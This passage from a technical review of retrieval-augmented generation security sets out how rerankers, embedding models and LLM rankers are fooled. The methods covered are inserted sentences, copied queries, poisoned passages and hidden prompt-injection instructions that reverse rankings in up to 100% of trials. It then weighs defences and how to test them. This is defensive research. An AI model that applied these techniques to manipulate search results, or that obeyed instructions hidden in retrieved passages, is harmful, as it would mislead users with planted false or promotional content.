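The last two columns of the table make rerankers look worse than they are. A passage that answers the question still answers it after someone adds an unrelated sentence, so it often deserves a place in the top five. The number of first places is a better measure of error. Tamber and Lin left the original passage, which the model had ranked first for the query, in the collection with the altered one, so the altered passage could come first only by outranking the same text without the unrelated sentence.

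The rerankers made this error in 1 to 17% of trials when the sentence was at the end, compared with 7 to 23% for the embedding models. The rerankers' error rate was at most 7% when the sentence was at the start.

A reranker gives each passage a single score, so it can't accept the useful part and reject the rest. An attacker can therefore insert an advertisement or a false claim into a passage that deserves its place in the top five, and the inserted sentence reaches the user or the reader model along with the answer.

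The attacker doesn't need to copy a genuine passage either. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write passages of about 100 words that answered each query, then put an unrelated sentence at the start of each. The rerankers ranked these passages first in 25 to 54% of trials, compared with 0 to 7% for altered passages from the collection. Part of the increase is because the generated passages had no clean original to compete with, but a real attacker who writes a new passage has the same advantage.

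Passages with hateful sentences ranked about as high as those with harmless sentences of similar length. With RankT5-base, passages with a hateful sentence at the start reached the top five 90% of the time, compared with 81% for the harmless ones. Training a model only on relevance does not teach it to treat the two differently.

### Size did not predict robustness

BGE-large let through more passages with unrelated sentences than BGE-base did. MonoT5-large did better than MonoT5-base on that test, but worse on passages that began with the query followed by random words, where it failed 44.5% of the time, compared with 33.8% for MonoT5-base.

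Training seems to matter more, and it can reduce one weakness while increasing another. RankT5-base and MonoT5-base are both built on the T5 language model but were fine-tuned differently. One copied query misled RankT5-base much less often than MonoT5-base (8.5% against 26.6%), but an unrelated sentence misled it more often (74.4% against 57.3%). The two E5 models show a similar pattern. The version without fine-tuning was the embedding model most easily misled by a single copied query, but one of the two least affected by unrelated sentences. An operator who tests a reranker against only one kind of insertion could therefore pick the wrong model.

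### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of human judges to grade passages. Developers also use these grades to train rerankers, so errors in the grades can spread to the rerankers.

Alaofi and colleagues compared nine language models with human judges on passages from the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks. The humans marked 33% of the passages as relevant. Depending on the instructions, GPT-4 marked 31 to 57% as relevant and Cohere's Command-R+ marked 70 to 84%. The human judges agreed with at least 82% of each stronger model's "non-relevant" labels, but only 39 to 69% of its "relevant" labels. Passages that the models wrongly marked as relevant contained more of the query's words than those they correctly rejected. For GPT-4, the wrongly accepted passages contained 80% of the query's words, compared with 69% for the correctly rejected ones.

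In Tamber and Lin's tests, GPT-4o was almost immune to queries copied into random passages, and never scored one 2 or 3 however many times they repeated the query at the start. But when they added a copy of the query to passages that GPT-4o had scored 2, it raised the score to 3 in 46% of cases. GPT-4o seems to resist copied queries only when the rest of the text is plainly off-topic.

GPT-4o also gave a 3 to 53% of relevant passages that opened with an unrelated sentence. By the wording of the scale, such a passage should probably get a 2, since it's no longer dedicated to the query. The share was 56% with two unrelated sentences, and 100% with one in a 200-word passage that GPT-4o had written itself. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave a 3 to 23% of the relevant passages that opened with an unrelated sentence, so the stronger model was easier to mislead. Both models date from 2024, and newer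 ones may behave differently.

### Instructions hidden in passages

A language model that ranks passages receives its instructions and the passages as one continuous text, so words in a passage can affect how it does the task. Parry and colleagues showed an early form of this with monoT5, whose input includes a few fixed words that mark the query, the passage and the verdict. They inserted such words into passages without targeting any particular query.

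The altered passages rose by an average of 51 to 64 places among 1,000 candidates with one size of the model, but with the largest they rose very little or dropped slightly. The effect was smallest near the top of the list, where it would matter most. Cross-encoders that use no such words were less affected, and BM25 wasn't affected. Inserting the word for a negative verdict raised passages more than inserting the word for a positive one, so the model wasn't just repeating a verdict it found in the text.

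Later attacks use whole instructions. In 2025, *The Ranking Blind Spot* tested two kinds, one that replaces the ranking task with an order to choose the attacker's passage and one that redefines what counts as relevant. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. When models chose between two passages, hiding an order in the rejected passage reversed the choice in 90 to 100% of cases across eight models, close to the 85 to 100% in the original experiment. GPT-4.1-mini reversed its choice 99% of the time.

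Larger models tended to be more vulnerable. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the attack's success rate in this test rose from 16% with 1 billion parameters to 61% with 4 billion and 99% with 27 billion. One likely reason is that larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The smallest Gemma model ranked passages much worse than BM25 even without an attack, so it isn't a safe alternative. One exception to the pattern is the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, against which the attack succeeded almost every time.

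Attacks on Flan-T5 succeeded far less often, about 3% of the time on average across the two kinds of instruction. The published averages understate its advantage because those for other models include a third task, ranking a whole list, which Flan-T5 couldn't perform and on which the attacks worked less well. On the two tasks it could perform, attacks on the 3-billion-parameter version succeeded 3% of the time on average, compared with 56% for a Qwen3 model and 46% for a Gemma model of similar size. Flan-T5 processes its input with an encoder, a separate component in which each word can draw on the words after it as well as those before. Yin and colleagues suspect that this helps, but the models also differ in their training data, so the cause is uncertain.

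To measure the damage to a full ranking, Yin and colleagues hid instructions in every non-relevant passage among 100 candidates. Averaged over 15 models, ranking quality (nDCG at 10) fell from 0.658 to 0.295. BM25 alone scored 0.506, so under this attack an operator would have got better rankings without a reranker. Flan-T5's rankings hardly changed. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rarely alter every non-relevant candidate. They also did not test rerankers that score one passage at a time, as an ordinary cross-encoder does.

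The same researchers' product-search study, described in the previous section, is more realistic because a single altered product had to pass through the whole system. Yin and colleagues found that a fixed block of instructions got its product recommended in 43.5% of cases when they guaranteed the product a place among the candidates, but in only about 15% when the search had to retrieve it first. Optimised strings of tokens succeeded in about 2% of cases or fewer. Three attacks that used a language model to write persuasive text for each query still succeeded in 40 to 54% of cases. The best of them did slightly better with a real search than without one, because its text repeated the query several times.

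### Detectors and stricter prompts

An operator can train a classifier to spot passages with inserted text and remove them before ranking. Tamber and Lin trained one on passages with copied queries, keywords and unrelated sentences. It missed at most 2.2% of the copied queries and keywords on any of seven test sets, and about 1% of the unrelated sentences, except in COVID-19 research, where it missed 9%. It wrongly flagged 0.3 to 1.4% of genuine passages in most collections and 3.2% in the financial one.

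At MS MARCO's rate of 1.2%, the classifier would remove about 106,000 genuine passages. That is a significant loss, but far smaller than the loss the perplexity filter caused against fluent text in Song and colleagues' tests. Tamber and Lin's conclusion that such classifiers often fail seems too harsh for this one. It better fits their second classifier, which they trained on hateful sentences instead of ordinary ones. That classifier missed 12 to 26% of ordinary unrelated sentences and flagged almost 13% of genuine passages in the financial collection, perhaps because the writing there is informal and sometimes coarse.

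Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made detectors of hidden instructions on their seven product-search attacks. They report F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. Meta's Prompt Guard scored 96% on the fixed instructions but almost zero on the two attacks that worked best in the full system. The other two detectors also missed most attacks.

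Yin and colleagues then trained Prompt Guard further on examples from 104 queries, which raised its average F1 to 96.9% on a test set with equal numbers of altered and genuine products. With nine genuine products for every altered one, F1 fell to 81.2%, and 29% of the flags were wrong. They attribute this entirely to the larger number of genuine products, but that alone would have raised the share of wrong flags from 2.8% in the balanced test to only about 20%. The detector therefore also seems to have misjudged genuine products more often. If only one product in a thousand were altered, well over 90% of the flags would be wrong. The training and test examples also appear to come from the same seven attacks, so the results don't show whether the detector would catch a new one.

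A stricter prompt needs no training. Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o to give a 0 to passages with harmful material unrelated to the query, and never to give a 3 to passages with random or unrelated content. On the 2019 queries, the share of passages with an unrelated sentence that got a 3 fell from 42.5% to 9.8%. But 89.5% still got at least a 2, down from 96.6%, and a 2 could be enough to keep them near the top of a ranking. For passages with hateful sentences, the share that got at least a 2 fell from 77% to 17%. The prompt also made GPT-4o's grades less accurate. Their average difference from the human grades rose from 0.56 to 0.64 points on the 2019 queries and from 0.46 to 0.56 on the 2020 ones.

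Tamber and Lin inserted their text without rephrasing anything around it. An attacker could have a language model blend the addition into the passage, which would make it harder to catch. The false passport passage would be even harder for the detectors and the stricter prompt to catch, because it contains no copied query, stray sentence or hidden instruction for them to find.

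## What do the two defences achieve together, and what must cover the rest?

A cap works on source labels and a reranker works on text. They complement each other against a flood of passages from one site, but only if the system applies a cap both before and after the reranker.

### Why a cap has to come before the reranker

Suppose the retriever passes a pool of 50 candidates to the reranker, and one site has published 45 crafted passages that outrank every genuine one. The passage the user needs ranks sixth among the genuine ones. The 45 crafted passages and the five best genuine ones fill the pool, so the needed passage ranks 51st and never reaches the reranker.

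A cap applied only to the final list can't recover genuine passages that crafted ones have crowded out of the candidate pool. Suppose the system returns ten results with at most two per source, and the pool holds five genuine passages, with the rest all from the crafted site. The system can then show only the five genuine passages and two crafted ones, leaving three places empty. Even a perfect reranker can't fill those places with genuine passages, because it only reorders what is already in the pool.

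If the system applies the cap of two to the pool, 43 crafted passages drop out and the next-ranked candidates replace them. The needed passage is now at rank 8, behind two crafted passages and five genuine ones. More generally, let N crafted passages, spread evenly over S sources, outrank everything genuine, and let c be the cap on the pool. If the cap removes no genuine passages, the one in place g among them has the rank

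$$\min(N,\,cS)+g$$

It reaches the reranker if this number is no larger than the pool size. The table shows how many sources an attacker needs in order to keep the sixth-best genuine passage out of the pool.

| Cap on the pool | Pool of 50 | Pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 19 |
| 2 | 23 | 48 |
| 1 | 45 | 95 |

In the example, filling the pool with two crafted and 48 genuine passages means going down to rank 93 of the original list. The system therefore has to fetch at least 93 candidates or, as Qdrant recommends, request a set number of sources from the database. The reranker still scores only 50 passages, so most of the extra work is vector comparison, which takes little compute.

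A strict cap on the pool can remove the right answer, because the retriever's scores decide which of a site's passages survive. If the answer about passport renewals is only the fourth-best match on the government's own site, a cap of two removes it before the reranker can move it up. An operator can instead use a loose cap on the pool, such as five, and a strict one on the final list. The final cap is necessary because up to five crafted passages from one site would reach the reranker, and all of them might end up in the top ten.

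### Five attacks against the two defences

The table compares five attacks, assuming ten results and a cap of two. "Both" means capping the pool, reranking it, and then capping the results. "Measured" means an experiment in an earlier section tested the defence against that attack or a closely related one.

| Attack | Cap | Reranker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding from one site | At most two places (inferred) | Genuine passages may miss the pool (inferred) | At most two places, and genuine passages reach the reranker (inferred) |
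| One optimised, unreadable passage | No protection (inferred) | With chunking, Joint-GCG's success fell from 94 to 32% (measured) | Same as the reranker (inferred) |
| One fluent false passage | No protection (inferred) | SilentRetrieval's success fell from 57.5 to 46.8%, and CRCP's from 92.8 to 92.2% with chunking (measured) | Same as the reranker (inferred) |
| Sybil sources | Two places per source, so five sources can fill the list (inferred) | Kept 3.75 of six crafted passages on average (measured) | Little more than the reranker (inferred) |
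| Edit to a trusted page | The page keeps its place (inferred) | 88 to 97% of good passages with an unrelated sentence at the end reached the top five (measured) | Little protection (inferred) |

All the measurements are in the reranker column, because none of those experiments included a cap. Some inferences are much safer than others. The limit of two places per site follows from arithmetic and holds whenever the source labels are right. It is only plausible that a reranker works as well on a capped pool as on an ordinary one.

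Two of the measurements don't match their rows exactly. Joint-GCG combines optimised tokens with a readable false text, so an entirely unreadable passage might do worse. Tamber and Lin's inserted sentences were off-topic, and a false sentence about the query's subject would probably lower a passage's score even less.

Together, the two defences therefore leave three main gaps: single fluent passages, Sybil sources and edits to trusted pages. Other defences either check for signs of manipulation during retrieval or limit how much any one passage can affect the answer.

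### Looking for manipulation at the retrieval stage

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks that use the embedding model and need no calls to a language model. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, embeds every fragment, and averages the embeddings within each possible group of fragments. Five fragments in groups of three give ten averaged vectors per document. The system then searches ten indexes, one for each grouping, and returns the documents that appear most often in the results.

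The averaging is meant to dilute text that an attacker has added to one part of a document. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that one affected fragment in a group does no harm. If the added text affects two of the five fragments, nine of the ten groups contain at least one of them, but only three contain both, so seven count as clean. If it affects three fragments, seven groups contain at least two of them, and the three clean groups lose the vote. RAGPart would therefore probably do little against CRCP, whose documents contain several passages that each match the query.

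RAGMask hides one short stretch of a document at a time and measures how far the similarity to the query falls. If the fall exceeds a threshold, RAGMask deletes the stretch, then ranks the documents again. This suits an off-topic document with a copied question at the top. But in a genuine document, the sentence that answers the question may also account for much of the similarity, so RAGMask could delete the answer if the threshold is low.

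In tests with four embedding models and two collections, RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced the success of all four kinds of attack used to make irrelevant documents rank highly. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, while RAGMask removed fewer relevant documents from the results.

The same tests show that a perplexity filter helps little against readable attacks. Unaltered documents had an average perplexity of 143. Adding a copy of the query lowered it to 119 on Natural Questions and 100 on a financial collection. The researchers also trained a language model to rewrite documents so that they kept their content and moved closer to the query without copying its words. The rewritten documents averaged 74 and 53, so a filter that discards text with high perplexity would tend to remove genuine documents first.

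Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't stop a false passage that is directly relevant, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", because it contains no added text to dilute or delete. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage could stop such a passage.

*ProGRank* describes a different test, which checks whether a passage's high score is stable. The system computes the score 20 times with small random disturbances, such as hiding some of the passage's tokens. Each time, it also computes the gradient g of the score with respect to a small part of the embedding model. It then measures how well the R gradients agree:

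$$\mathrm{Rep}=\frac{\big\|\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} g_r\big\|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\|g_r\|^2}}$$

If all the gradients are the same, Rep is 1 and the passage gets no penalty. If they all have the same length but half are perpendicular to the other half, Rep is 0.71. The penalty, −ln(Rep), is then 0.35, which is large compared with cosine scores, since those can't exceed 1. A second penalty grows with the largest disagreements. The idea is that a passage optimised word by word often depends on a few tokens, so its score reacts differently when they are hidden.

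The system multiplies the penalties by a weight meant to be near 1 for high-scoring passages and near 0 for the rest, but the published formula doesn't achieve this with cosine scores. A passage 0.3 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.57, and one 0.3 below it gets 0.43, so the penalty is almost as strong for passages with no chance of reaching the top results.

The defence cut the average success rate of three attacks, as judged by a language model, from 76–91% to zero on all three datasets. When the attacker optimised passages against the defence, the rate rose to only 1.6–3.4%. But the final tests used about 80 questions per dataset, with 50 genuine passages per question. Zero successes in 80 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%.

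All three attacks add optimised tokens to the text, which is what the stability test is designed to catch. A fluent passage that discusses the question has no obvious reason to be unstable, and *ProGRank* doesn't claim that every crafted passage is. The method took 4.7 seconds per query. When there was no attack, it lowered answer quality from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA and from 0.24 to 0.20 on MS MARCO, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.23 on Natural Questions. Each dataset has its own quality measure, with a maximum of 1.

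### Limiting what one passage can do to the answer

Another approach limits the effect of false passages that reach the reader. Qian's passage isolation does this, and combined with hybrid search and reranking it lowered SilentRetrieval's success rate from 57.5% to 21.3%.

RobustRAG, an earlier method of this kind, also has the reader answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers by majority vote over keywords or next-word probabilities. But keyword voting loses much of a longer answer's content. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this loss by voting on which passages to keep, then having the reader write one answer from the kept passages together.

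1. The reader answers the question from each passage separately. Passages that don't address the question drop out.
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
3. The system finds the largest group of passages with no contradictions inside it. If several groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The reader writes the final answer from that group.

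If seven passages support "three weeks" and three support "three days", the group of seven wins. With ten passages, the method needs 11 calls to the reader and 45 comparisons.

Shen and colleagues put a hidden instruction into one of ten passages. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. Scores for Natural Questions are the percentage of correct answers, and scores for written biographies are a language model's grade out of 100.

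| Defence | Questions: no attack | Questions: attack at rank 1 | Questions: attack at rank 10 | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: attack at rank 1 | Biographies: attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG resisted the attack, but even without an attack it lowered the quality of the biographies by about 20 points, compared with about one point or less for ReliabilityRAG.

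For larger sets, Shen and colleagues sample small groups of passages and choose the higher-ranked ones more often. They report decent accuracy even when the attacker controls 20 of 50 passages, but in that test the crafted passages held the lowest ranks. Each rank has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so the bottom 20 together have only 3.7% of the total weight. Five crafted passages at the top would have 41%, and 65% of two-passage samples would contain at least one.

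This matters because the method uses a high rank as a sign of reliability. That may be reasonable for web search engines, whose operators have fought ranking manipulation for decades. In plain vector search, attackers optimise their documents to rank highly, so the weights would have to come from something else, such as signatures or a source's record.

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) changes how the language model processes the retrieved passages. The model normally reads them as one text, so a crafted passage can affect how it represents a genuine passage that comes later. The paper's method, Sparse Document Attention (SDAG), blocks attention between passages but still lets the question and the answer draw on all of them. It needs no extra calls to the model.

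The table shows results for Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ten passages. RAGDefender is a filter that uses the similarities between retrieved passages to find crafted ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the share of correct answers in brackets, both in percent.

| Crafted passages among ten | No defence | RAGDefender | SDAG | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
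| 1 | 36 (35) | 18 (35) | 10 (37) | 6 (31) |
| 2 | 47 (27) | 19 (35) | 24 (28) | 12 (31) |
| 3 | 55 (20) | 20 (38) | 43 (20) | 14 (34) |

SDAG works well against one crafted passage but much less well against three, while the filter performs about the same in both cases. A cap of one passage per source would limit an attacker with a single site to the case SDAG handles well. SDAG also reduced attack success more than it increased correct answers, so for some questions it only replaced the attacker's answer with another wrong one.

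SDAG also protects less well when the crafted passage is close to the genuine ones in embedding space. With five passages, one of them crafted, attacks against SDAG succeeded 23% of the time when Dekel and colleagues chose the crafted passage closest to the genuine ones, and 15% when they chose the farthest. An attacker who can see which passages a system retrieves could exploit this. SDAG still did better than ordinary attention when the attacker revised the passage after seeing the genuine ones or the system's response.

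Operators can use SDAG only with models whose attention they control, which excludes most commercial services. It also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, though brief further training restored it.

### From few malicious passages to few malicious sources

ReliabilityRAG has a mathematical guarantee. If at most one-fifth of the k passages are malicious and the model that compares answers makes few enough mistakes, the chance that a malicious passage is in the chosen group shrinks towards zero as k grows. If that model makes no mistakes, the method works as long as fewer than half of the passages are malicious.

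The guarantee says nothing about how an attacker might get more passages in. Without a cap, one site could supply all ten. With a cap of c, an attacker with S sources has at most cS passages, so the condition becomes

$$cS\le\frac{k}{5}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad S\le\frac{k}{5c}$$

The table gives the number of malicious sources a system can tolerate under each version of the guarantee.

| Passages | Cap | One-fifth limit | Perfect comparison of answers |
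|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

A cap therefore makes the defence depend on an assumption about how many sources an attacker controls, instead of how many passages they write. Sources may be harder to get, since one person can write any number of passages, but the cap doesn't show that an attacker will have few of them. Even under a cap of one passage per source, an attacker with three domains can supply three of ten passages, which exceeds the one-fifth limit. A trusted page that anyone can edit also counts as a possible malicious source.

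The proof holds only if the comparison model makes very few mistakes. With eight genuine passages among ten, the model must mark a pair of genuine answers as contradictory less than 6.25% of the time. With 40 among 50, the limit is 1.25%. The model that Shen and colleagues chose is about 91% accurate on a standard test of the task and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Short answers to factual questions may be easier to compare, but these scores don't establish an error rate near 1%. For systems of ordinary size, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

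Genuine passages also have to address the question. Suppose the final list contains two crafted passages, two genuine ones with the right answer, and six that are off the subject. After the six drop out, the two groups are tied, and the higher-ranked passages win, which an attacker may well control. A strict cap can make such a tie more likely if it replaces a good site's third and fourth passages with irrelevant ones from elsewhere.

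### A benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences under the same set-up, with 100 target questions for each type of attack. Contriever ranked passages by cosine similarity, and GPT-4o-mini answered from the top five. The defences include RobustRAG and several filters, but no cap or cross-encoder. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions in percent. TrustRAG combines a filter that groups similar passages with further reasoning by a language model.

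| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Vector-length filter | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, copied question | 62 | 60 | 61 | 31 | 5 |
| Hidden instruction, copied question | 94 | 94 | 94 | 28 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88 | 89 | 89 | 26 | 4 |
| Hidden instruction to refuse | 85 | 85 | 85 | 53 | 1 |

The perplexity and vector-length filters had almost no effect. For the length filter this was to be expected, because the system ranked by cosine.

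RobustRAG reduced the success rate of every attack in the table, but only to between 26 and 53%. The conditions were far outside what a majority vote can handle, since the published retrieval scores imply that crafted passages held most of the five places, and nearly all of them for the copied-question form of PoisonedRAG. A per-source cap would have changed that if the passages had come from one site, but not if the attacker had spread them over five sites.

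TrustRAG kept the success of all 13 attacks at 6% or below on this dataset, with 67 to 82% of answers correct. The paper's conclusion that current defences do not provide robust protection seems too harsh for these results. But a filter that groups similar passages can more easily detect crafted ones when they make up most of the list. In Dekel and colleagues' tests, RAGDefender, which also relies on similarity, lowered attack success only from 41 to 33% when one of the five passages was crafted. TrustRAG's low rates may therefore not hold against an attacker with a single passage.

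The benchmark also shows that crafted texts succeed less often when they compete with more genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues made a medium and a large version of each collection by adding more texts with the correct answer. On Natural Questions, the success rate of PoisonedRAG with a copied question fell from 62% to 11% in the medium version and 3% in the large one. The rate for CorruptRAG-AK, which tries to make each crafted text as effective as possible, fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. On MS MARCO, CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded 44% of the time in the large version.

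Most questions in the original Natural Questions collection had only one correct text among the top five. A cap on the pool helps more correct texts reach the reranker, but only if they exist. If they all come from one good source, a strict cap weakens this protection by excluding some of them.

Newer work suggests that filters and genuine evidence may not be enough, even together. In *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026), the attacker controlled one of several sources while the correct evidence stayed in place, and the share of wrong answers rose from 1% to 68%. A cap of one document per source would still admit the attacker's source. The crafted text had an average perplexity of 12.2, against 10.3 for untouched text, and the reader often credited the false answer to a trusted source.

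### How to test a pipeline

An operator who measures only the final answers can't tell which defence stopped an attack. A test should record what happens after each stage, both with crafted passages in the collection and without them.

| Stage | With crafted passages | On honest queries |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and cap on the pool | Number of crafted passages in the pool, and whether the needed passage is there | Needed passages that the cap removes |
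| Reranking | Share of the crafted passages in the pool that reach the top ten | Ranking quality with and without the reranker |
| Cap on the results | Places held by each source and by each attacker | Correct answers to questions that one source covers best |
| Answer | Attacker's answers, other wrong answers and abstentions | Correct answers, abstentions and time per query |

Suppose a crafted passage reaches the pool for 90% of targeted questions, survives reranking in 60% of those cases, and then produces the attacker's answer half the time. The overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27%. These rates have to come from the same run, because a retrieval filter may remove the passages that the reranker would have demoted anyway. Multiplying rates from separate tests can therefore make the combined defences look more effective than they are.

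The system also needs a run without crafted passages, because reader models sometimes give the "attacker's" answer by chance. It also helps to check separately whether the needed passage is still in the pool. If crafted passages crowd it out, the system may abstain or give some other wrong answer, which the attack success rate would not count.

Tests should start with fixed attacks from published papers, then adapt the attack to each defence. An adaptive test of the cap gives the attacker one source, then two, then more, until the success rate stops rising. To test the reranker, the attacker optimises documents against a similar model. To test a detector, the attacker optimises them against the detector's own score. For methods that combine answers, the crafted passages should rank highly and support the same false claim. Every test should also include a plain, fluent false answer with no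 optimisation, because several defences are least effective against it.

If attacks are rare, the harm a defence does to honest users can easily outweigh its benefit. Suppose attackers target one query in 10,000. A defence that lowers accuracy on honest queries by one percentage point then loses about 100 correct answers for every attack it could prevent. This may still be worthwhile if the attack would produce a false answer about a medicine dose, so an operator might reserve the defences that reduce accuracy most for subjects where errors do serious harm.

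An average over ordinary questions can also hide losses on particular kinds of question. The test therefore needs enough questions of three kinds: those that one source answers best, those where only one source has published a correction so far, and those about events that several honest sources report in similar words.
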